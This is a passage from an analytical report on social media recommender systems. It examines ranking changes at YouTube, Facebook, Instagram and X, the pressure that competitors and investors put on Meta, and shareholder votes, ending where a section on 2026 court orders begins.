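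Volichenko's other arguments are less convincing. He said that only one person in 50 posts a photo or video to Instagram on a given day, implying that low use doesn't make a feature worthless. But one person's post can entertain thousands of others, whereas a break reminder helps only the person who receives it. He also said that Instagram had introduced the reminders even though most teenagers hadn't wanted them. Their dislike could be a reason to leave the reminders off by default, but he didn't give it as one.

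The two men could both be telling the truth. Volichenko knew what his team had proposed and what answer it got, while Mosseri could see the whole company and competing priorities that a data scientist wouldn't have seen. Mosseri was also defending decisions he was responsible for, in a case where the states were seeking roughly $200 billion. Volichenko had no comparable stake, but he had been at Instagram for less than a year. As reported, he attributed the refusal to leadership without naming the person who made it.

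Contented former employees appear less often in this record because someone who thinks the company handled safety well has little reason to contact a journalist, and the states' lawyers had no reason to call them to testify. A dozen critics from companies with tens of thousands of staff therefore can't show how common their experience was.

Interview studies include some people who have never gone to court or to the press. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI systems fairer and more accountable. Many said their employers acted mainly after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and judged staff by metrics that took little account of this work. These accounts resemble what Volichenko and Béjar said about Meta. However, the study covers AI work in general, and people frustrated by their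 jobs may have been more willing to take part.

For *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed 10 people who build recommender systems and 20 who use them, on Chinese platforms that sell services such as meals and travel. The practitioners had made various efforts to protect privacy and earn trust, but the users considered them insufficient. The researchers attribute such disagreements partly to differences in objectives and power. Staff can therefore sincerely believe they have done a lot while their users still feel unprotected. The platforms were chosen partly because some of the researchers already worked with the companies' staff, so the sample may favour cooperative interviewees.

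## Ranking changes that companies chose to make

Despite the obstacles that insiders describe, several companies have deliberately changed what their feeds favour, sometimes within days. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, reviewed earlier examples and found a common sequence of three steps:

1. Staff identify an outcome they want more or less of, such as clickbait.
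2. They build a way to measure it, usually a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled.
3. They adjust the recommender. They can add the measure to a model's training goals, favour product changes that improve it at launch review, or move individual items up or down when the software builds a feed.

Only the third step changes what users see, and it can be very quick if the company has already done the first two. For a new problem, the research, metrics and training data take months or even years. Stray and colleagues criticise companies for tackling problems one at a time, often once those problems are widespread, because one remedy can cause the next problem. For example, they warn that optimising for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

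### From views to watch time at YouTube

In 2012, YouTube changed its recommendations to favour watch time over clicks. Cristos Goodrow had taken charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, and his team had trained the software to maximise clicks. Views surged, but according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the team then noticed that the software counted every click as a success. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on several videos of people talking about the fight before finding it, and each of those clicks counted.

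On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Creators who had relied on misleading titles phoned to complain about lost income, and one said he would be unable to pay his mortgage.

YouTube wrote later that year that total viewing rose immediately, while Softpedia reported that it had fallen. Both could be right if they used different starting points. By Softpedia's figures, people watched 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January and 2.96 in March 2011. With 20% fewer views, total viewing would have been about 7% lower than in January. But views were roughly the same as a year earlier, so total viewing was probably about a third higher than in March 2011. By 2015, YouTube said watch time was growing by 50% a year.

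The episode is good evidence that a company can change what a large recommender optimises for and tolerate a sharp fall in its best-known metric, but weak evidence that it will give up engagement. Watch time is also a measure of engagement, and longer viewing gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements. The company told creators it was optimising for how much a video contributed to "a longer viewing session".

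Moving beyond watch time took much longer. YouTube already had viewing times in its logs, but it had to build the survey-based measure of satisfaction described earlier. Fortune (2019) reported in April that YouTube was planning a metric called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. The choice mattered because YouTube used such metrics in deciding staff pay and designing its recommender. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system running on YouTube that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of videos meant to maximise long-term satisfaction, while keeping the trade-offs between several goals stable. Satisfaction therefore became part of the ranking, but YouTube's public accounts don't show whether it ever accepted a lasting fall in watch time in exchange.

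### Borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them through search and subscriptions.

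The measurement step needed a lot of human judgement. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that up to nine outside evaluators rated each sampled video, with doctors advising on medical claims. Engineers trained models on the ratings and used the models to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. By December YouTube had made more than 30 changes. It reported a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent on this content through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and YouTube decided which videos counted.

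Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, independently checked YouTube's claim. Every day for 15 months, they collected the videos YouTube recommended after the latest upload from each of about 1,080 news and information channels. A classifier estimated which of the 8 million recommendations led to conspiracy videos. The share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to 3% by early June 2019, a drop broadly in line with YouTube's figures.

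Faddoul and colleagues found a smaller reduction when they gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos. By this measure, the share of conspiracy recommendations rose steadily after May 2019, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy. The audit counted recommendations instead of viewing time and used no personal viewing history, so it doesn't refute the 70% figure, but it suggests that the improvement was less stable than a single average implies. The researchers found few recommendations on the three subjects YouTube had named, while other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. YouTube's classifier seems to have worked best where the company had defined the problem most narrowly or was under the closest scrutiny.

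Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, cite another audit that found an even sharper drop. Channels from a network of politically extreme creators fell from 7.8% of recommendations in early February 2019 to 0.4% in the second half of the month. Buntain and colleagues themselves studied links posted on Twitter and Reddit. On both sites, sharing declined for the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending and for videos from the extreme network. But on Reddit, sharing rose for videos from channels that specialise in conspiracies. These channels may have moved to milder material that the classifiers missed, but the study can't confirm that.

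The policy probably cost YouTube very little, because borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing. Even if they had made up a full 1%, all of it from recommendations, and people had watched nothing else instead, a 70% cut would have reduced viewing by only 0.7%. The real loss must have been smaller, since some people found the videos in other ways and many would have watched something else. YouTube also says many advertisers refuse to appear beside such content, so each view is a lost chance to earn money. It calls responsibility "good for business", which is plausible in this case but doesn't show what the company would do if responsibility conflicted with profit.

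The change lasted for at least two years. By March 2021 YouTube had extended it to every country where it operates, aiming to keep recommended borderline content below 0.5% of views. In December 2024 YouTube loosened its content moderation, but this concerned which videos may stay on the site, not which ones it recommends. The step became public in June 2025, and BU Today discusses it in *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation*. In 2026, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested for a narrower harm by setting up accounts posing as teenage girls and searching for eating-disorder content. Tubefilter (2026) reports that YouTube's new policies had made a noticeable difference, though one recommendation in nine was still harmful.

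### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook spent months before the 2020 US election preparing the "break-glass" measures that disrupted the chronological-feed experiment. A few days after the vote, staff showed Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about the election were spreading fast. Roose and colleagues report that he agreed to increase the weight of "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ), Facebook's existing score for news publishers. CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. The score was already part of the ranking, though it normally had little influence, so Facebook had done the first two steps long before and needed only days for the third.

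A second measure dealt with posts that might contain hate speech or incite violence. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, explains that Facebook reduced each post's distribution by a percentage equal to the software's confidence that it broke the rules. A post rated 30% likely to break them lost 30% of its distribution. If the confidence figures were accurate, 70 of every 100 such posts broke no rules, and they lost as much reach as the other 30. Facebook had to accept this to catch most of the harmful posts, because its software seldom produced high confidence figures. Executives hesitated at first but gradually agreed.

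In a staff meeting the week after the election, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". In December Facebook confirmed that it had withdrawn the extra weight for NEQ, according to Deccan Herald. It had already stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November. It resumed those demotions after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, then ended them again at the end of the month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet showing that Facebook had reversed as many as 22 measures at some point after the election.

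Frances Haugen said the company did this "to prioritize growth over safety". But Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, wrote that Facebook had introduced the measures in case a surge of activity overwhelmed its normal enforcement, and had turned some off gradually as warning signs such as user reports returned to earlier levels. This is a sensible reason to stop demoting posts on weak evidence, which also demotes many harmless posts, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop favouring reliable publishers, who don't become less reliable when a crisis ends.

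*Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft memo by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack, says Facebook's measures were regarded as successful and that some of its leaders hoped to keep them. It attributes weak decisions at the company to fear of accusations from the political right. Bagchi and colleagues mention another explanation from employees, who said Facebook removed the safeguards to help growth. Neither explanation can be tested properly, because no published figure shows how much the NEQ change reduced engagement.

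Among its other measures, Facebook kept excluding groups less than 21 days old from its recommendations and demoting videos from publishers with low NEQ scores. It dropped other restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced growth a lot relative to the harm they prevented. Jackson, who helped write the committee memo, could describe only 12 of the 63 measures, so it is unclear whether lost growth also decided most of the other cases.

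### Less politics, then more

In February 2021, Facebook began testing a feed with less political content. Social Media Today, citing internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal, reports that Zuckerberg ordered the change because politics had become so divisive that he thought people would use Facebook more without it. The company expanded the tests that August and had applied the policy worldwide by July 2022.

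Meta's reduction of political content changed the feed a great deal but didn't bring the benefits Zuckerberg wanted. Engagement didn't rise, and the share of US users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. An internal presentation quoted by Techdirt warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they already saw, but were bothered by the divisiveness and misinformation in it. By January 2023 Meta had softened the most aggressive version of the reduction, according to The Washington Times (2023), though a spokeswoman said people had wanted less politics overall and the company had given them that.

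Meta could detect political posts and demote them, but it chose a poor goal. Demoting hostile or false political posts would have matched the complaints better, but it would have required much harder judgements and drawn more accusations of bias.

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) estimated how Facebook's ranking changes affected news in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They compared 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations with posts by 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues. Reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. Reactions to the non-news pages rose, and news organisations kept posting at a steady rate, so a general decline of Facebook can't explain the fall.

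| Period | Reactions to a typical news post |
|---|---|
| Before April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| From June 2023 | 520 |
| Just before December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

The 78% fall is relative to an election period, when people react to news more than usual. Relative to the period before that, reactions still fell by about 66%. Reactions are only a proxy for how often people saw the news, but Talaga and colleagues checked them against data on views. They also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, although the policy applied to news in general.

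On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the policy. Talaga and colleagues link this to the 88% rise in reactions shown in the last two rows, which occurred among low- and medium-quality outlets but not the best ones. They estimate that the rise began around 9 December, a month before the announcement, with an uncertainty range from mid-November to mid-January. Donald Trump's election victory may therefore have caused part of the rise. The data end in mid-February, too early to tell where reactions settled.

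Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta switched off the system that demoted likely misinformation in the United States. Meta had promised that system to lawmakers and regulators after the 2016 election. The system used signals such as a page's history of sharing false news and comments from readers who didn't believe a post. The software still worked, so switching it off reflected what the company wanted.

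### Pinterest and X

Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive since 2022, has described changing the value model to give less weight to viewing time and more to deliberate actions, such as saving a picture. The change had his support, but the evidence is weaker than in the YouTube cases because it rests on an executive's account of his own company. Saving is also a form of engagement, though it probably shows what people want on reflection better than viewing time does.

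Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X, is a more extreme example of control from the top. In February 2023 the journalists Casey Newton and Zoë Schiffer reported that Musk was angry because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had reached more people than his own. Engineers worked through the night and multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The company later reduced the multiplier. No survey, classifier or long experiment came first. The change was meant to get one account more views, which the software already counted.

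The following month Twitter published part of its ranking code. Documentation released with it listed a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. Outsiders could work out how the formula would rank two posts for a user, but only if they had the predictions for that user. X's 2026 description of its newer system omits the weights, so it is harder for outsiders to check whether the owner has changed them.

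Studies of the feed give better evidence of its effects than of who intended them. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their political opinions shifted to the right. Moving people in the other direction had no comparable effect. In 2021, before Musk bought the company, Twitter's own researchers had found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. The 2023 experiment doesn't show how much Musk added to the effect.

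### Comparing the explanations

The table leaves out Pinterest, for which there is no measured effect to compare.

| Change | Lever | Time needed | Known effect on engagement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube watch time | Target metric and ranking goal | About a year of study, then one day | 20% fewer views, then growing watch time | Kept, with satisfaction added |
| YouTube borderline videos | Classifier and demotion | Several months | Less than 0.7% of viewing at most | Extended worldwide |
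| Facebook news quality | Existing score, higher weight | Days | Unpublished | Removed within weeks |
| Meta political content | Demotion in stages | 17 months | No rise, contrary to Zuckerberg's hopes | Reversed after four years |
| Musk's posts | Multiplier for one account | About a day | Unpublished | Multiplier reduced |

Decisions by top executives explain fairly well why some changes happened quickly. Zuckerberg and Musk got what they asked for within days when the necessary scores already existed. But these decisions don't explain why a change lasts, because an executive who can approve a new weight can remove it just as easily. The two YouTube changes became part of the ordinary metrics and models that many teams worked with, which may have helped them last.

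The lasting changes fit better with the idea that companies kept what did little harm to their business. Ranking by watch time soon brought YouTube more advertising, and borderline videos were too small a share of viewing to matter much. Facebook's restrictions on groups are the most useful comparison because the company, the election and the staff were the same for all of them, and Facebook dropped the ones that an internal study had found reduced engagement. None of the lasting changes is publicly known to have permanently reduced engagement. The political-content policy does not fit the pattern, since Meta kept it for years without the gain it had hoped for.

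Outside pressure helped start several changes. Legislators and the public had criticised YouTube's recommendations before 2019, and Facebook feared being blamed for a disputed election. YouTube made its 2012 change without such pressure, after finding that its own metric was misleading. Pressure can also end a policy. Facebook's critics on the right opposed demotions that its critics on the left demanded, and Meta dropped two of its main policies on political information around the time a new president took office.

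Narrow harms are technically easier to reduce because they are easier to classify. YouTube reduced flat-earth videos more reliably than conspiracy theories in general. *Mark Zuckerberg wants to bring back the 'OG' Facebook experience* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Facebook announced in April 2025 that it would cut the reach of posts with excessive hashtags or unrelated captions. Such posts are fairly easy to recognise, and few people will defend them. But a good measure isn't enough to keep a change in place. Facebook had a working score for news quality before the election and still had it in December, when it removed the extra weight it had given that score.

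Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as low cost and narrow harms often go together. Companies are also more likely to publicise changes that worked. Still, the cases show that an engagement-based feed can be steered, though they are much weaker evidence that companies will steer one at a lasting cost to themselves.

These changes also show that whether a company can control its ranking should be tested separately from whether the change benefits users. Multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 was very effective at getting him what he wanted, but there is no reason to think it helped anyone else. Meta's demotion of political content also worked, in that people saw far less news, but Meta's own research found that most users hadn't asked for less. YouTube has the best claim to have helped its users because it asked them to rate what they had watched, though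 the company still chose the questions and decided how much the answers would count.

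## Evidence of pressure from competitors and investors

A company that can change what its feed recommends may still believe that doing so would hurt its business. Rivals could take users from a calmer app, and shareholders could sell if people spent less time on it. Meta is a good test of both claims because it faced a strong new rival in TikTok and has had to report its results every quarter. It is also unusual, since its shareholders can't remove its chief executive.

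### Instagram's response to TikTok

TikTok launched in the United States in August 2018 with a feed of short videos, mostly from people the user didn't follow. Instagram answered with Reels, which it launched in more than 50 countries in August 2020 and soon moved to the centre of the app's navigation bar. In mid-2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it was "no longer a photo-sharing app". He named TikTok and YouTube as serious competition and announced tests that would put more recommended videos in the main feed.

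By July 2022 some Instagram users had a feed that filled the screen with one post at a time, as TikTok's does, and included many posts from strangers. The photographer Tati Bruening started a petition to "make Instagram Instagram again", and on 25 July Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared her complaint. Mosseri defended the changes the next day. On 27 July Mark Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations made up about 15% of the Facebook feed and slightly more of Instagram's, and that he expected this share to more than double by the end of 2023. A day later Mosseri told Platformer that Instagram would withdraw the full-screen design and temporarily show fewer recommendations.

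Mosseri said the usage figures for Instagram's new design weren't good, so the complaints and the metrics favoured the same decision. The decision therefore doesn't show that Instagram gave up engagement to please its users. Mosseri also said Instagram would show more recommendations again once they had improved. In January 2023 he admitted that Instagram had shown people too many videos and too few photos in 2022. But in April 2024 Zuckerberg said that AI recommendations supplied more than half of what people saw on Instagram.

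Reels also shows that Meta can tolerate lower revenue for years to gain viewing time. In 2022 the company warned investors that Reels earned less than the older formats it was displacing. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to an internal document, Instagram users were spending 17.6 million hours a day on Reels, less than a tenth of the time people spent on TikTok. Meta disputed the figures. It continued with Reels, which by late 2025 was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year, and people were spending over 30% more time watching video on Instagram than a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. Meta has shown much less willingness to give up viewing time for some other benefit.

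Meta faced real competition. When Judge James Boasberg dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's case against the company in November 2025, he relied partly on evidence that people who couldn't use Facebook or Instagram turned to TikTok and YouTube, and vice versa. This supports the assumption in the two-platform payoff table that a rival can take business from a restrained company. But it doesn't show how many people would leave an app that still worked but had a calmer feed.

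Competition from TikTok explains why Instagram adopted short recommended videos better than it explains Instagram's safety decisions. For example, Instagram's growth team forecast that private accounts would reduce its daily teenage users by 2.2%, but the forecast doesn't separate teenagers who would have moved to TikTok from those who would have put their phones down. Only the losses to TikTok would support the claim that competition prevented the change.

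### Meta's attempt to bind its rivals

Meta made the competition argument openly when it settled with the states in August 2026. In its announcement to investors, it wrote that "teens move fluidly between dozens of apps a day" and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures (Meta, 2026). About $5 billion of the payment and the strictest time limits depend on whether rivals accept comparable terms. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, points out that if the measures make Meta's products less profitable, Meta has an obvious interest in imposing them on competitors too.

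This fits the idea of a company caught in a race. However, Meta keeps the $5 billion if its rivals never meet the conditions (PPC Land, 2026), so agreeing to the clause would also make sense for a company that expected them to refuse. The clause also gives the states a financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube, which could help Meta even if restraint has little to do with it.

Meta also agreed to a first set of limits that apply for five years regardless of what its rivals do. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that no company can restrict use on its own. But Meta might not have agreed without a trial, since the threat of a large verdict had made refusing more expensive.

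### Why managers might sacrifice the future

Investors could influence a company even without asking for anything. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein modelled a manager who cares about both today's share price and the company's long-run value. The manager can raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, for example by neglecting maintenance. Investors see the earnings but not how the manager produced them, and they treat high earnings now as a sign of high earnings later.

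In a simplified version, the manager moves an amount b into current earnings, which costs the company ½kb² in long-run value. Each unit of earnings above what investors expected raises the company's market value by m. If the manager gives the current market value a weight of w and long-run value a weight of 1 − w, the best choice for the manager is:

b = wm / ((1 − w)k)

Suppose w = 0.2, m = 4 and k = 0.5 (invented numbers). The manager then moves 2 units. Investors can work this out, so they subtract 2 from the reported earnings. The company loses 1 unit of long-run value and gains nothing. But if the manager stopped, reported earnings would be 2 units lower than investors expected, and the market value would fall by 8. The manager would count that fall as a loss of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the recovered long-run value as a gain of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

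A company can raise engagement with its feed this quarter by sending more notifications or allowing more clickbait, and lose visits later, as Facebook did in the experiment that removed quality terms from its ranking. Outsiders can't see the ranking weights, so they can't easily tell whether engagement rose because the product improved or because the company borrowed from future engagement. In the model, b is zero when w is zero, so a chief executive who doesn't care about the current share price has no reason to borrow from the future.

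Many managers seem to care about meeting short-term earnings targets. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Some 55% would delay a new project for the same reason, even if that sacrificed a little value, and 78% would give up some value for smoother earnings. The survey recorded what executives said they would do rather than what they did, but they have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to sacrifice their employer's money. Because the survey is more than twenty years old and covers many industries, it is evidence that short-termism is common, but not that it governs any particular social media company.

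### What share prices reveal

Share prices offer a more direct test, because a few falls followed news about engagement.

| Trading day | Company | Change | What investors had just learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2018 | Facebook | −4.5% | A feed change would reduce time spent |
| 1 February 2018 | Facebook | +3.3% | Time spent had fallen by about 5%, and revenue was strong |
| 26 July 2018 | Facebook | −19% | Revenue growth would slow and profit margins would shrink |
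| 27 July 2018 | Twitter | −21% | Monthly users had fallen by 1 million and would fall further |
| 25 October 2018 | Twitter | +15% | Monthly users had fallen by another 9 million, but revenue beat expectations |
| 3 February 2022 | Meta | −26% | Weak revenue forecast, and several other pieces of bad news |
| 26 August 2026 | Meta | +1.1% | Settlement with the states |

The fall in Facebook's share price on 12 January 2018 is the clearest sign that investors dislike a loss of engagement, because the company published no financial results that day. Zuckerberg had said the change would help the business in the long run, and a vice-president, John Hegeman, had told Reuters that advertising would be unaffected, but investors evidently had doubts. On 31 January Facebook reported that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, yet by the next evening its shares were worth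 more than before the announcement. Investors accepted the loss of time once they saw that revenue hadn't suffered.

Twitter's results in July and October 2018 also suggest that investors cared more about revenue than about the number of users. Its shares fell in July after it reported a loss of users, which it blamed partly on its removal of spam and fake accounts. That fall could look like a punishment for removing the accounts, but Twitter's shares rose in October, when it reported a much larger loss of users.

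It is impossible to assign the two largest falls to one cause. With its July 2018 results, Facebook reported fewer daily users in Europe, where new privacy rules had taken effect, and forecast slower growth and higher spending. In February 2022 Meta announced all of the following on the same evening:

- Facebook's daily users had fallen for the first time.
- Apple's new privacy settings would cost Meta about $10 billion in sales that year.
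- People were moving to Reels, which earned less, and TikTok was a growing competitor.
- Revenue in the next quarter would be lower than analysts had expected.
- The division that makes virtual-reality products had lost $10 billion in 2021.

The share price fell 26% in response, but the size of the fall doesn't show how much of it was due to TikTok, which could have accounted for 3 percentage points or 15. The forecast makes the causes even harder to separate, because it already included the expected effects of Reels and Apple's settings.

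Analysts can partly separate the effect of company news on a share price by subtracting the movement of the whole market. Meta's shares fell by 8.2% in late March 2026, after two juries had found against it in cases about young users, according to Barchart's *Reddit, Meta, Roku, Snap, and Pinterest shares plummet*. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) links a fall of that size to the verdicts. But the Nasdaq index also fell by 2.38% on 26 March as oil prices rose, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, March 26*. If Meta's shares would otherwise have moved with the index, the market's fall leaves about 5.8 percentage points unexplained. That remainder could still reflect expected damages, expected limits on the apps, or both.

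Investors' reaction to the August settlement was small and changed during the day. Meta's shares were down 0.4% in early trading (Reuters, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case*, 2026), up 4% at one point (Raghunath, *Meta Stock Surges as Company Reaches Major Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026), and closed up 1.07% at $576.14 (Webull). The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributes the rise to relief that Meta had avoided the risk of a far larger verdict while keeping personalised feeds and ad targeting.

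Share prices respond to the difference between the news and what people expected, so a rise doesn't mean that investors thought the new limits would cost nothing. If investors had expected the case to cost Meta $40 billion and then estimated the cost of the settlement at $25 billion, including lost advertising (both figures invented), Meta's market value should have risen by $15 billion, or about 1%. The same settlement would have lowered the price if nobody had expected the lawsuit.

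Rivals' share prices are also hard to interpret. Snap's fell by 8 or 9% that day, which may have been because investors expected it to have to accept similar limits, or because Pennsylvania had sued it the day before.

### How Meta reports engagement to investors

Companies also tell investors which measures matter. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said revenue depends mainly on how engaging the apps are and how well the company earns money from that engagement. The number of ads shown rose by 14% in a year and the average price by 12%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 28%, close to the reported 27%. Li attributed the extra ads to engagement, new users and changes in how many ads people see, but didn't give the share of each.

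Li then reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage, and time spent on Facebook video by 9%. A year earlier, Meta had credited better recommendations with 5% more time on Facebook and 6% more on Instagram, according to its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Li also described Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, which raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. She called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can just as well mean that the content has become harder to stop consuming.

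On the call, Li presented even tools that give users control as a success in retaining them. Instagram users can now describe in words what they want from their recommendations, and Facebook has a similar feature called Shape Your Feed. Li said early results showed more than 80% retention among people who used it. That might be because the feature improves their feeds, but people who bother to write instructions for Facebook were probably already keen users.

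A sustained fall in time spent would therefore be awkward to explain to people who have heard about growth every quarter, but this doesn't prove that Meta sets its teams goals for it. Investors' attention to engagement is also partly a result of what executives choose to tell them, and companies can change what they report. Twitter stopped publishing its monthly users in 2019, a few months after its July 2018 fall, and replaced them with a count of daily users who could see ads. Meta stopped publishing Facebook's daily users in 2024.

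### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's ordinary shares carry one vote each, while the class that Zuckerberg holds carries ten. In 2024 this gave him about 58% of the votes with 14% of the economic interest, according to SHARE, a Canadian group that advises investors. His share of the votes cast at a meeting is higher because many other shareholders don't vote. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post about the annual meeting in May 2026, recalculates the results without his votes.

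| Shareholder proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Judging by the two columns, Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes. A proposal he opposes would therefore fail by 69 to 31 even if every other voter supported it. Other shareholders can't vote him out or literally force his decisions.

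The child-safety vote also suggests that Zuckerberg is not the only obstacle. The proposal only asked the board to study whether it could tie executives' pay to progress on child safety, yet 89% of the votes other than his went against it. Most independent investors wanted more power over Meta, but they didn't support this proposal. They may have cared about children's safety but thought that bonuses were a clumsy way to improve it. Proxy Impact reports that 36 institutional investors, managing $3.6 trillion, wrote to Meta in 2024 about both its pay arrangements and its child-safety practices.

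Meta's board argued that the existing pay programme already gave executives enough reason to act on the company's priorities. Proxy Impact answered that the programme contained no measurable condition on child safety. Zuckerberg would in any case be hard to motivate through pay, because he receives a salary of $1, no performance bonus and no share awards tied to results.

Investors can put more pressure on a company when its founder lacks such control, as happened at Twitter before 2022. Twitter had one class of shares, and in early 2020 the investment firm Elliott Management bought a stake and tried to replace Jack Dorsey, the chief executive. Dorsey kept his job under an agreement that gave Elliott a board seat, and Twitter announced a goal of increasing its daily users by at least 20% that year. In 2021 it set a target of 315 million daily users by the end of 2023. This is fairly good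 evidence that shareholders can push a company towards growth targets, but Twitter was growing slowly, so a different owner might have wanted similar targets.

### Pressure on a chief executive who can't be removed

Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, but they can put pressure on him by selling their shares. In October 2022 the share price fell by about 25% in a day after Meta forecast heavy spending, much of it on data centres and virtual reality. Two weeks later Meta cut 11,000 jobs. Investors got savings, but not from virtual reality, the project many of them disliked most. That division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

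Something similar happened with AI. Meta's shares slid in October 2025 after the company said its costs would grow much faster in 2026 (AM 920 The Answer, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). In July 2026, Meta still planned to invest $130 to $145 billion that year (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg can evidently withstand investors' displeasure to pursue something he wants.

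These sums make the cost of some rejected safety changes look small. In 2020, Instagram held back Project Daisy, which would have hidden like counts and which a test predicted would reduce Instagram's revenue by 1%. Even 1% of the whole company's revenue was only about $0.9 billion that year, while the virtual-reality division lost $6.6 billion. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Zuckerberg expected virtual reality to pay off eventually and nobody expected that of hidden like counts. Still, it suggests that Meta declined the change because it thought the benefit was worth less than the cost, not because investors would have blocked the spending.

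Staff are a more plausible source of pressure. Technology companies pay engineers partly in shares that they receive over several years, and Meta's shares lost 64% of their value in 2022. An engineer promised $200,000 of shares at the start of that year would have had $72,000 worth by the end, and a rival could offer to make up the difference. The risk of losing staff gives executives a reason to care about the share price even if they can't be sacked. But the share price is a weak incentive in any one ranking decision. If a safety change lowered it by 1%, the same engineer would lose $2,000, which probably matters less to them than a bad performance review for missing a target.

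The cost of capital matters more than it did a few years ago. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta had $83.7 billion of debt and invested $31.1 billion, leaving only $784 million of free cash flow (the cash left after such investment). Losing 1% of that quarter's advertising revenue would have meant about $594 million less before tax, or three-quarters of that free cash flow. Meta also held $90.3 billion in cash and securities, so lenders couldn't have forced it to protect engagement. But an executive who wants to spend this much on AI has a strong reason to avoid even small losses in the business that pays for it.

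Zuckerberg's own wealth gives him a similar reason. His votes at the 2026 meeting correspond to about 342 million shares, worth roughly $197 billion at the price on settlement day, so a lasting fall of 1% would cost him about $2 billion. Unlike Stein's manager, he can ignore a bad quarter, because he doesn't need to sell soon and nobody can dismiss him for it. He is therefore well placed to approve a change that loses sessions for six months and gains them later. But if a change permanently reduces profit, a long horizon only makes the loss larger. Whether he accepts such a change depends on how much he values the benefit to users, and other shareholders can't block or force it.

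## What happened when courts and regulators required changes

In 2026 courts began ordering changes to Instagram and Facebook, including some that Meta had considered and rejected years earlier. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders, but he has to obey court orders. If engineers can make such a change within a few months of a judgment, technical difficulty probably didn't prevent Meta from making it earlier.

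### Two verdicts and an order in New Mexico

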